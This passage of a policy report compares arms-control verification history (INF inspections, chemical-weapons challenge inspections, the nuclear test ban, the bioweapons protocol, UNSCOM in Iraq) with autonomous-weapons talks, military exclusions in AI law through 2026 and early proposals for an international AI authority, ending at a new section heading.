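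Coe and Vaynman test their argument on arms races between the world wars, in the Cold War and over Iraq. The interwar record fits it well. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships without any inspectors, because a battleship takes years to build and spies could watch the dockyards. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors, and Britain did not want inspectors. In 1932 the Admiralty warned the Cabinet that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was tolerable only while other countries did not know. Ministers feared the French would see that Britain could not keep its promise to defend them. Along with the empire and the airlines, this fear made Britain reluctant at the Geneva disarmament conference.

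Coe and Vaynman's Cold War evidence is more mixed. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers with inspections on the ground, and the talks failed. The first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement succeeded without inspectors in 1972 because it limited missile silos and submarines, which satellites could by then count, instead of the missiles inside them. But as they note in their appendix, a freeze in 1964 would also have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers. By 1972 it had largely caught up, so better satellites cannot be the whole explanation.

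### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The main Soviet missile at issue, the SS-20, travelled on a truck that could move at night. Satellites could not keep track of it, so the US government wanted to send inspectors.

In March 1987 the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union each be allowed to visit any suspect site in the other's territory at short notice, with no right of refusal. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts* reported that Soviet inspectors could in principle have asked to see CIA headquarters. An official said that the United States would then ask to see the KGB's, and that he expected both sides to show restraint. Time reported that some hard-liners saw the demand as a way to make Moscow reject the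 treaty.

Moscow accepted the principle of on-site inspection. In April 1987, Mikhail Gorbachev offered the American Secretary of State more thorough inspections than Washington was ready for, according to records published by the National Security Archive (2019). The chief Soviet negotiator, Yuli Vorontsov, said the Americans wanted inspectors only at the gates of missile factories, while his government would let them inside.

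The FBI, the CIA and some NATO allies resisted the American proposal because they feared the Soviet Union might agree to it. The idea of Soviet inspectors in an American missile plant "drove our people up the wall", a Pentagon official told Time. Colleagues called the plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory. In late August the United States sharply cut the number of sites it wanted opened to inspection.

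American officials denied that they had softened their position. *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports their explanation that Gorbachev had just agreed to eliminate the missiles altogether instead of keeping 100 warheads on each side, and that a ban is easier to check. A ban is easier to check in one respect, because any missile an inspector sees is a violation, whereas under a limit of 100 the inspector has to work out whether it is the 101st. But a ban does not reduce the number of places where someone could hide a missile. In the same report, Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger gave the other reason for trimming the plan, which was that the Soviets must not use verification to acquire American technology.

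A government can test whether a demand is sincere by accepting it, much as the first section suggested testing an objection by removing the term that a government objects to. Washington had asked for unlimited inspection for years, expecting a refusal, and withdrew the demand when no refusal came.

The final treaty named the places that inspectors could enter. The two governments exchanged lists of their missiles and sites, and inspectors then checked the lists. American inspectors carried out 114 inspections and Soviet inspectors 31 in this opening round of 1988, according to an official history republished by the Federation of American Scientists. Inspectors also watched the missiles being destroyed and confirmed that each base had closed. After that they could return to listed sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first. Many of the American missiles were in Western Europe, so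 Belgium, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Britain signed a separate agreement to admit Soviet inspectors (Richter, *Implementing the INF-Treaty*). By the end of May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet.

The hardest problem was a factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, which had assembled the SS-20 and went on making a permitted long-range missile, the SS-25. The two had the same first stage, and an SS-20 could have left the plant inside the larger missile's canister. Opening every canister would have revealed far more about the SS-25 than the Soviet Union would allow. American engineers built an X-ray scanner for the factory exit that measured only the second stage, where the missiles differed. Inspectors could use it to confirm that a canister held no SS-20, but they learned little else. The Soviet side watched the machine closely and later complained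 that its images were a few centimetres larger than the rules allowed. In return, Soviet inspectors lived beside a missile plant at Magna, Utah. Designers of AI verification tools now look for similarly narrow measurements.

Coe and Vaynman cite memoirs and Politburo accounts to explain why the Soviet leaders changed their minds. When the Politburo discussed inspections of conventional forces in August 1986, the chief of the General Staff objected that foreigners would "see all that shame", meaning the poor state of Soviet divisions. The political leaders overruled him. They had concluded that the army was mostly hiding its own disorder, and foreign inspectors would also help Gorbachev find out what his generals were doing. Revealing Soviet weakness might have invited an attack in 1946, but by 1986 the country had thousands of nuclear warheads and less to fear from being inspected.

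The arrangement did not offer certainty. The CIA's deputy director told the Senate that nobody could guarantee that the Soviets had not hidden a missile somewhere (*DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring*). This risk was tolerable because the Soviet army could never test hidden missiles in flight, and a few of them would have added little to the large Soviet long-range arsenal.

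Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States later accused Russia of testing and deploying a banned cruise missile, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019. Even if inspections had continued, inspectors at the old SS-20 sites might not have found a new weapon made elsewhere.

### Challenge inspection and managed access

Many ordinary factories could make chemical weapons, so inspecting only a list of declared sites would not have been enough to verify a ban. In 1984 the United States proposed a worldwide ban with compulsory inspections on demand, including at government sites. The administration was divided that spring, according to a CIA memorandum quoted by Coe and Vaynman. The office of the Secretary of Defense supported unimpeded access to all military and government-owned facilities. The State Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the intelligence agencies did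 not want to propose anything the United States could not accept itself. In 1987 the Soviet Union came out in favour of compulsory inspections, and by 1991 the United States and Britain were looking for ways to limit what inspectors would see.

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and came into force in 1997. Inspectors from its organisation in The Hague routinely visit declared stockpiles and chemical plants. Under Article IX, any member can also request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, declared or not, and the other state has no right to refuse.

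A member that suspects a warehouse in another member state sends its evidence to the organisation's director-general and its 41-member Executive Council. The Council has twelve hours to stop the inspection as frivolous or abusive, which takes a three-quarters majority, or 31 votes. Inaction therefore lets the inspection go ahead, whereas in international bodies it usually protects the accused. The host gets at least twelve hours' notice before the team lands. It may dispute the boundary of the site, but it must bring the team to a perimeter within 36 hours of arrival and let it inside within 108. The inspectors can watch the exits in the meantime, and they then have up to 84 hours to inspect the site. The host can therefore delay entry for about five days after the first notice, which is long enough to lock up documents but hardly long enough to remove every chemical trace from a production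 line.

Once inside, the team works under managed access, procedures that Britain had tried out in practice inspections of its own military sites. The host can remove papers, switch off computers and cover equipment with sheets. It can ask inspectors to choose a few rooms at random instead of entering all of them, or limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals. In a hangar with a secret aircraft, for example, the host might cover the aircraft and let one inspector walk round the walls and take a swab. A host that withholds access must make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion another way. The convention also allows for constitutional rules on searches, much as the UN Atomic Energy Commission did when it suggested warrants in 1947.

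These terms satisfied the American chemical industry, which had taken part in trial inspections and lobbied for the treaty. The Senate approved it in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions. One condition requires officials to get a criminal search warrant for a challenge inspection if the site's owner does not consent.

The implementing law that Congress passed in October 1998 went further. It allows the president to refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories outside the United States, and exempts some plants that handle listed chemicals only in low concentrations. The warrant rule can be reconciled with the treaty, but the president's power to refuse cannot, because the purpose of Article IX was to guarantee inspections that a country could not refuse. The ban on exporting samples weakens an important safeguard,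 since several independent laboratories would otherwise check the same sample. Arms control specialists warned that other countries would copy these exceptions.

Nobody knows how a president would use the power, because no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first quarter-century, even of Syria, which many members accused of hiding weapons. A government that requests one may have to reveal how it got its information. If the inspectors find nothing, it looks foolish, and the other state may retaliate with a request of its own. Routine inspections have worked much better. They apply to every member on a schedule, so nobody has to make an accusation first. Inspectors checked the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, ending with the last American munitions in July 2023.

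### The test-ban vote of 1999

An older dispute about inspectors had shaped the first nuclear test ban. The Soviet Union said that compulsory inspections would amount to espionage. By early 1963 it would accept two or three inspections a year on its soil, while the United States wanted seven. The two countries settled that summer for a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground, where instruments alone could not always distinguish an explosion from an earthquake.

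The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It relies on a planned network of 337 stations and laboratories to detect shock waves and airborne radioactive particles. If the network picks up something suspicious, a member can request an inspection of up to 1,000 square kilometres, under managed access. At least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council must approve the inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless that treaty's own Executive Council votes to stop it.

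On 13 October 1999 the US Senate rejected the test-ban treaty by 48 votes to 51, with one senator voting "present". Approval needed 67 votes. The opponents, led by Republicans such as Jon Kyl and Jesse Helms, argued mainly about cheating and the condition of American weapons. A country could muffle a small test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, and *The Washington Post* had reported ten days earlier that the CIA could not reliably monitor low-yield Russian tests. Opponents said the United States would obey the ban even as its warheads aged. The computer simulations and laboratory experiments meant to replace testing were still unproven, and the directors of the weapons laboratories would not promise that they would work. If a defect appeared, allies under American protection might doubt that protection and build their own bombs. Opponents also disliked the treaty's unlimited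 duration and thought a violator's friends could too easily deny the 30 votes needed to approve an inspection.

President Clinton's administration replied that a new nuclear state would learn little from a test too small to detect. The United States had conducted more than 1,000 tests, more than all other countries combined, and had stopped in 1992. A ban would therefore hold other countries to a restraint the United States already observed, and would give it access to stations and inspections on foreign soil that it could not get otherwise. Clinton also promised to consider withdrawing under the treaty's supreme-interests clause if his advisers could no longer certify an essential type of warhead. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs supported ratification.

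Party politics affected the result. The Senate leadership allowed less than two weeks between scheduling the debate and holding the vote, and 62 senators signed a letter asking for a delay. Four Republicans voted for the treaty, and no Democrat voted against it. But the substantive dispute was mostly about the security objection, which managed access could not address. The two sides disagreed about how small an undetected explosion had to be before it no longer mattered.

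Later evidence favours the treaty's supporters on detection. A National Academy of Sciences panel concluded in 2002 that a complete monitoring network would make it hard to hide tests above one or two kilotons, even in a cavity. In 2006 more than 20 of the network's stations recorded North Korea's first test, which was smaller than that. The United States also went on certifying its arsenal without test explosions for more than thirty years. Senators did not have this evidence in 1999. The treaty has still not come into force, because 44 named states must ratify it and some, including the United States, have not.

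### The rejected bioweapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest germ-weapons programme in history. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Under an agreement that year, American and British experts visited civilian laboratories in Russia, and Russians made return visits. Russia never opened its military laboratories, and the visits stopped within a few years.

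From 1995 a group of the Biological Weapons Convention's members negotiated a protocol to add verification. The chairman's text of March 2001 required states to declare their biodefence work, their high-security laboratories and certain other plants. A new organisation would make a limited number of visits to these sites, chosen at random, and could investigate suspected violations anywhere.

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States would not support the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention and that redrafting could not fix it. He said that it would neither detect violations nor deter a country that wanted biological weapons. A fermenter that makes vaccine can also grow anthrax, and a weapons programme may need only a small building that its staff can clean in a few hours. He also argued that visits by inspectors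 would expose American defences against germ attack and drug companies' trade secrets, and that the protocol threatened export controls, which Iran and several other states had tried to weaken during the talks.

European governments and other supporters answered that nobody had promised certainty. They argued that declarations and visits would make a secret programme harder to hide and give officials a reason to ask questions. The protocol included managed access, and several countries had held trial visits at biotechnology plants without losing secrets. Supporters also complained that the United States had pressed for weaker visits during the talks and then rejected the protocol for being weak.

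Mahley was probably right that an inspector could not prove the absence of a germ-weapons programme. Covering equipment with a sheet also protects secrets less well in biology than in chemistry, because a company's most valuable secret may be the organism in the sample. But he left in place a convention with no visits at all. His argument about biodefence also looked different six weeks later, when *The New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly built a small plant that could have made biological agents and a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and had planned to produce a more potent strain of anthrax. Officials said the work was defensive and legal, but other governments might not have believed them, and the United States would have been very suspicious of the same projects in Russia.

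In 1991, too, the United States opposed monitoring for the Biological Weapons Convention primarily to protect its own biodefence programme, according to a study that Coe and Vaynman cite. At the review conference in December 2001, the United States moved to end the negotiating group's mandate, and the meeting adjourned for a year. Because Washington had ruled out any amended version of the draft protocol, nobody learned whether stronger protection for biodefence sites would have changed its position.

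### Espionage through the UN inspections in Iraq

After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. IAEA inspectors handled the nuclear part, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. Iraq had to let inspectors go anywhere. UNSCOM had few staff of its own and relied on governments for experts, equipment and intelligence.

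Iraq said from early on that the inspection teams contained spies. In January 1999 American officials told *The New York Times* that American agents had worked under cover as inspectors. In March *The Washington Post* reported that American intelligence had also hidden listening equipment in the UN's remote monitoring system for nearly three years, without telling UNSCOM's leaders, and had used it to follow Iraqi military communications. UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, denied that his organisation had spied for anyone, which may have been true as far as he knew.

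Coe and Vaynman, drawing on a 2018 study by Gregory Koblentz, add that the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. At the time the United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. They mostly obstructed visits to his palaces and to the Special Security Organisation, which hid weapons documents and also guarded Saddam himself. An honest inspector had good reason to investigate it, but his findings would also have been useful to an assassin. When American and British aircraft bombed Iraq in December 1998, after the inspectors had left, their targets included the security services.

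The secrecy objection was therefore correct in this case, but many American officials took Iraq's obstruction as proof that it still had weapons, when it had suspended its programmes by 1996. Iraq had also lied about its biological weapons until 1995, and investigators later concluded that Saddam meant to resume work once sanctions ended. A government may obstruct inspectors because it is hiding weapons, because it fears spies, or both, so obstruction alone does not show its motive.

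The Security Council tried to fix the design in December 1999 by creating a new commission that employed its inspectors as UN staff instead of borrowing them from governments. Its head, Hans Blix, insisted that governments should give the commission intelligence but receive none from it. Iraq admitted the new inspectors in November 2002, under threat of war, and they entered a palace within days. The United States invaded four months later. The invasion weakens Coe and Vaynman's claim that there would have been no war without the trade-off, because the American government had come to want regime change as well as disarmament.

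### Which objections better design removed

The design of inspections did most to address the secrecy objection, and it worked best where inspectors could separate what they needed to know from everything else. A scanner could check the fixed size of a missile's second stage, and a swab could detect the recognisable trace of a nerve agent. Germ weapons have no comparable mark. In Baghdad, the same office held the evidence and the ruler's security plans, and covering the plans would have hidden the evidence too. More trustworthy inspectors might have helped there, but only if Iraq believed that none of them were spies.

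The security objection shrank but did not go away. Every scheme left some cheating undetectable, and senators accepted that for medium-range missiles in 1988 but not for nuclear tests in 1999. They were judging what a cheater could do with what he hid, and better instruments can only reduce how much he can hide. On enforcement, the drafters of the chemical convention let inspections start without a vote but allowed a vote to stop them. Congress then gave the president his own veto over inspections in the United States. Managed access already protected the secrets that the veto would protect, so the remaining American objection was about who makes the final decision on American soil.

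This design work also depended on governments wanting an agreement. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that rivals have to be open to a deal before anyone can usefully work out how to verify it. American engineers developed the Votkinsk scanner because both leaders wanted the INF Treaty. In 2001 the US government did not want the kind of bioweapons protocol on offer, and it did not ask anyone to look for a comparable verification method.

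## Autonomous weapons talks and the exclusion of military AI from treaties, 2013 to 2026

Governments have not agreed on a binding rule for autonomous weapons after more than a decade of talks, even though the leading proposals do not involve foreign inspectors. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without anyone approving the strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who switches it on may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Drones whose pilots pick each target remotely are not autonomous, but some older weapons without modern AI are, such as the automatic guns that warships use against incoming missiles.

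In November 2013 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and a few others, agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. They held informal meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the group's history.

### The consensus rule and the rolling text

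The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision, as only five states can in the Security Council. They last restricted a type of weapon in the mid-1990s, when they banned blinding lasers and tightened the rules on mines. A 2003 protocol deals with clearing unexploded munitions.

The parties have a second protection, because a new protocol binds only those that separately accept it. The United States, for example, joined the convention in 1995 but did not accept its protocol on incendiary weapons until 2009, and then with a reservation. A government that disliked a protocol on autonomous weapons could let the others adopt it and stay out. If it blocks the protocol instead, it must be worried about more than being legally bound. A rule that most states accept can still put pressure on the rest, discourage buyers of their weapons or make allies reluctant to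 fight alongside them.

In 2021, the parties asked the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023, they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding (reprinted in United Nations, 2025). The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept a "rolling text" of the wording states had provisionally agreed on and revised it as the talks went on.

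The December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* covers weapons combined with technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Delegates disagreed about whether to keep the word "lethal". Keeping it could leave non-lethal autonomous weapons unregulated. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, Austria warned that adopting a poor definition only to reach consensus could damage the subject for decades. The United States answered that the group could have both quality and consensus.

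Many of the states that want rules would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants to prohibit weapons whose effects are unpredictable and weapons that directly target people. It would restrict the others, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. These restrictions could limit what a weapon may attack, over what area and for how long, and require that a person can switch it off. A gun that defends a warship from missiles on the open sea could remain legal, while a drone that circles a town for hours looking for anyone who resembles a fighter would be illegal.

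*Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that, on the last day of the experts' final session, diplomats doubted any text would survive American and Russian opposition. The group adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026, but only after substantial cuts. Politis' *Όπλα AI χωρίς «φρένο»* summarises an analysis by Human Rights Watch, according to which negotiators removed references to the design and development of the weapons, along with requirements that a weapon's workings be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. They also narrowed the text from international law as a whole to humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that the United States and Russia also forced out a duty for people to review AI-selected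 targets. The text still recognised that compliance with humanitarian law requires human judgement and control.

### What governments want

The United States argues that humanitarian law already covers these weapons, and that autonomy can spare civilians if it makes attacks more accurate. Its military policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that lets the Pentagon decide how much is appropriate.

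Russia denies that any new law is needed. It has told the expert group that each state should choose its own forms of human control, which is a direct claim of sovereignty. It also says that the CCW is the right place for these talks and opposes moving them to the General Assembly, but its conduct inside the CCW makes this argument hard to believe. Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, describes how in November 2024 Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the meeting restricted observers, so the parties had to meet informally.

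India also prefers the CCW and has called a binding treaty premature. It has warned against stigmatising a technology with civilian uses. This concern is related to its older complaint that arms treaties preserve other countries' lead.

China has supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons since 2018, but not on developing them. It defines an unacceptable weapon as one that is lethal, works without human intervention from start to finish, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately and extends its own abilities by learning. Almost no weapon that armies want would meet all five criteria, so China can support a treaty on those terms while giving up very little.

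The governments seeking a treaty worry that nobody will be accountable when a machine kills the wrong person, and that cheap autonomous weapons will reach armed groups. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counts 130 governments that favour a binding instrument, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). Human Rights Watch counted 76 that were ready to start negotiations.

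The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions (Human Rights Watch, *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations*, 2024). Russia and India had voted against it in committee and China had abstained, according to Computer Weekly's list of votes by country. The Assembly's 2024 vote was 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. In December 2025, the vote on its resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) was 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United States voted for the first two resolutions but against the third. In October 2026, 163 states voted in committee for a text calling on governments to negotiate an instrument.

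The objectors have a serious security argument that they do not always make openly. An enemy can jam the radio signal that an operator uses to steer a drone. If one army gives up autonomy and its rival does not, jamming stops the first army's drones while the rival's keep attacking. Verification would also be very difficult, because the remotely piloted and autonomous versions of a drone may differ only in their software. A state could therefore abandon the limits through a software update that no satellite could see.

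Supporters of a treaty can point to the CCW's ban on blinding lasers, which states have largely kept even though it has no inspectors. But armies had less use for blinding lasers than they have for autonomous drones. The laser ban is a better precedent for restricting weapons that target individual people than for restricting drones' ability to keep flying when jammed. A treaty that banned some weapons and regulated others could treat the two differently.

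### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed beforehand to start negotiations and finish them within a year. Most delegations supported a binding protocol by 2028. Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and objected to the participation of observers, including the European Union. It also reports that the United States proposed negotiating over five years.

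On the final night, negotiators removed the disputed terms one at a time, which tested Russia's objection in the way the first section suggested. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* gives the best account. It is by Løvold (2026), who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. The night began with a proposed "protocol", which would have been binding. To win over Russia and the United States, the majority changed this to an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and a presumption that it would become a protocol, and then dropped the presumption. At about two in the morning, the draft mandate was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal force left open. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate"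 had been changed to "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

Fear of a binding treaty cannot fully explain this. By two o'clock the draft contained no binding obligations, and Russia could have vetoed every later step and refused the result. It apparently did not want the negotiation to begin. A more ordinary explanation is that the head of the Russian delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow allowing him to accept negotiations of any kind, although Moscow could have sent them.

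The American role is less clear. Løvold holds both countries responsible for the outcome. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* relays a Guardian report in which diplomats said that the Americans, unlike the Russians, had looked for consensus. The United States also said that Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed human control of these weapons that week. Antena 3's report contradicts itself about Europe, listing European and NATO states as willing to accept a new protocol but then naming Britain, France and Germany among the opponents of a binding law. Head Topics reports that France was trying to combine binding and non-binding provisions, which may explain some of the confusion.

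Under the final mandate, the expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" but noted that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, told the Associated Press that governments were putting off the decision for two more years. Both are partly right, since the mandate keeps the verb "elaborate" from 2021, which means the parties still haven't agreed to negotiate. But the verb's object has changed from "possible measures" to "an instrument", and the experts now have a draft.

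Governments that want a treaty could avoid the veto by negotiating one elsewhere, as governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. But the United States, Russia, China and India joined neither of those treaties. Members can also leave when they feel threatened. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would leave the mine treaty because of the danger from Russia.

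### Declarations and summits

If states objected mainly to binding law, voluntary promises should be much easier for them to accept. The United States proposed a set of such promises in February 2023, in its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The declaration covers weapons and other military AI, such as software that plans supply routes or analyses images. Governments that endorse it promise to review the legality of new systems, test them throughout their use, train their operators and keep the ability to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. Each government checks its own compliance.

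By the end of 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but not China, Russia or India. The first version included a promise of human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version that other governments joined in November 2023 did not.

A series of summits on military AI, started by the Netherlands and South Korea, has also produced voluntary texts. In The Hague in February 2023, about 60 governments, including the United States and China, supported a general call to action. Russia was not invited, and India and Israel attended but did not sign. In Seoul in September 2024, 61 governments, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more specific "blueprint for action", which included human control over the use of nuclear weapons. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present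 signed a declaration. The signatories included Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, but the United States and China both declined.

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem in A Coruña as a prisoner's dilemma. This is the security objection again, though it is odd for it to apply to a text nobody could enforce. American policy had also changed between the summits, and some attendees blamed tension between Washington and its European allies. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence about the wording, but it does show that removing legal force is not enough to keep the major powers in.

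The nuclear votes follow the same pattern. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France stated that they would keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In October 2025 a General Assembly committee voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, for a resolution demanding that control, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States and Russia opposed it. The United States, at least, is very unlikely to have objected to the principle of human control. A government may accept a rule as its own policy and still not want other states to define it or ask about progress.

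### Three clauses that leave the military out

Governments have had more success with agreements on civilian AI. Most of these agreements contain a national-security exclusion, a clause that exempts military or security activity from a law, treaty or mandate. The exclusions differ in strength.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024, a binding law on AI products, preserves member states' powers over national security in Article 2(3). The same article exempts AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever type of organisation supplies or uses them. The exemption therefore covers a private contractor working for an intelligence service as well as the service itself. The European Commission's 2021 proposal excluded only military uses, and member governments added defence and national security during the negotiations.

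The Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation with 46 members, opened a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024. Article 3 treats national security and defence differently. A party may apply the convention to its national security activities but "shall not be required to" do so, on the understanding that those activities respect international law, including human rights law, and its own democratic institutions. The article excludes defence unconditionally: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." That wording closely follows the Council's founding Statute of 1949.

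In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created, without a vote, a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue between governments. The resolution limits both to the "non-military domain", so governments excluded military AI even from bodies that can study and discuss AI but cannot make rules. The Assembly handles military AI separately through its disarmament committee, where the Netherlands proposed three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026.

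### One model, two customers

Suppose a company in an EU country sells a general-purpose AI model. A public hospital uses it to rank emergency patients by urgency, and the army uses it to rank possible targets, with an officer approving each strike.

The AI Act classes AI systems for emergency triage as high-risk. Once the high-risk rules apply, the supplier of a triage system will have to assess its risks, test its accuracy, build in automatic logging and explain its limits to the hospital. Staff must be able to overrule the system. The hospital will have to report serious incidents and have trained people supervise the system.

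None of these duties covers the army's use, even if the army buys the same product, because the exclusion in Article 2(3) applies "with or without modification". If the company markets one system for both purposes, it must still meet the civilian requirements, so the army also gets a better-documented product. Those requirements do not apply to a version built only for the army. They do apply if the army lends its system to the police to watch a demonstration, since policing is not a military purpose.

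The Act has separate duties for the underlying general-purpose model. The company must document the model and, if it is among the most powerful, evaluate its dangers and protect it from theft. These duties begin when the company puts the model on the EU market. They improve what both customers receive, but they do not require testing how well the model distinguishes soldiers from civilians.

| Rules | Ranking patients | Ranking targets |
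|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose model | Apply to the company | Apply to the company if the model is also on the civilian market |
| AI Act, high-risk system | Apply | Do not apply to the army's use |
| Council of Europe convention | Applies if the country is a party | Does not apply |
| UN panel and dialogue | May examine the use | May not examine it |
| Humanitarian law | Does not govern ordinary care | Applies in armed conflict |
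| Draft rules on autonomous weapons | Do not apply | Probably do not apply, because an officer approves each strike |

The last row matters because much military AI only advises people. If the officer has twenty seconds for each target and nearly always agrees with the ranking, the software strongly influences who dies but would fall outside the December 2025 definition of an autonomous weapon. Humanitarian law would still require the army to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Under Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, the state must also check whether a new weapon would be lawful. The state does this check itself and need not publish the result. Lawyers disagree about whether software that only recommends targets counts as a weapon.

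### Can the exclusions be justified?

Governments' first defence of the exclusions is that no agreement would be possible without them. EU law strengthens this argument, because the Treaty on European Union makes national security "the sole responsibility of each Member State". An AI Act that covered armies would have faced opposition in the Council and probably a challenge in court. The United States, Britain and Israel all signed the Council of Europe convention on its first day, and they probably would not have done so if it had covered their armed forces. This is an inference, because nobody offered them that text, but the refusals in Geneva and A Coruña make it a reasonable one.

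The AI Act's preamble adds that international law is the more suitable framework for military AI. Product-safety law is indeed poorly suited to weapons, because a rule against harming people makes no sense for a missile and a public register of high-risk systems would show an enemy what to prepare for.

Critics reply that the exclusions exempt the uses of AI most likely to kill people or secretly monitor them. Humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict, so it does not limit an intelligence service that uses AI to monitor journalists in peacetime. Human rights law does, but in general terms, and it lacks the AI Act's testing and record-keeping requirements. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that a government cannot escape EU privacy law just by saying a measure protects national security. Digital rights groups argue that the Act's broad exclusion encourages governments to make that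 claim again.

The events of 2026 also weakened the argument that military AI belongs in a specialised forum. Among other things, the AI Act requires the hospital's system to be accurate and traceable, and to come with clear information about how it works. In September, negotiators in Geneva deleted very similar requirements for autonomous weapons. A government can reasonably say that civilian law is the wrong place to regulate its army, but that position is much harder to defend if the government also blocks rules in the forum meant for the purpose.

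A narrower exclusion of military AI was possible. Under the national security clause in the Council of Europe's convention, governments are exempt from the convention's duties but are still expected to respect human rights and democratic institutions. A similar clause for defence could have required states to test military AI and keep records for their own legislatures, without disclosing anything abroad. Objections based on security and secrecy would have had little force against such a clause, though the Council's Statute would have been an obstacle to adopting it in Strasbourg.

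## Proposals for an international authority over advanced AI, 2023 to 2026

While governments kept military AI out of their agreements, researchers and company executives proposed much stronger international bodies. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote with two colleagues that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. The authority would inspect the most powerful AI projects, require audits and restrict how companies released their systems. It would leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to each country. In June António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said he favoured an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but added that only the UN's members could create one.

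More detailed plans followed. Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten reviewed them in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) and recommended a treaty that would require audits of AI projects above a certain size and allow a network of government safety institutes to pause them. The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, a campaign that wants more than this, takes its name from the American proposal of 1946. That plan failed, so the campaign presumably chose the name for the plan's ambition.

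### The nuclear comparison

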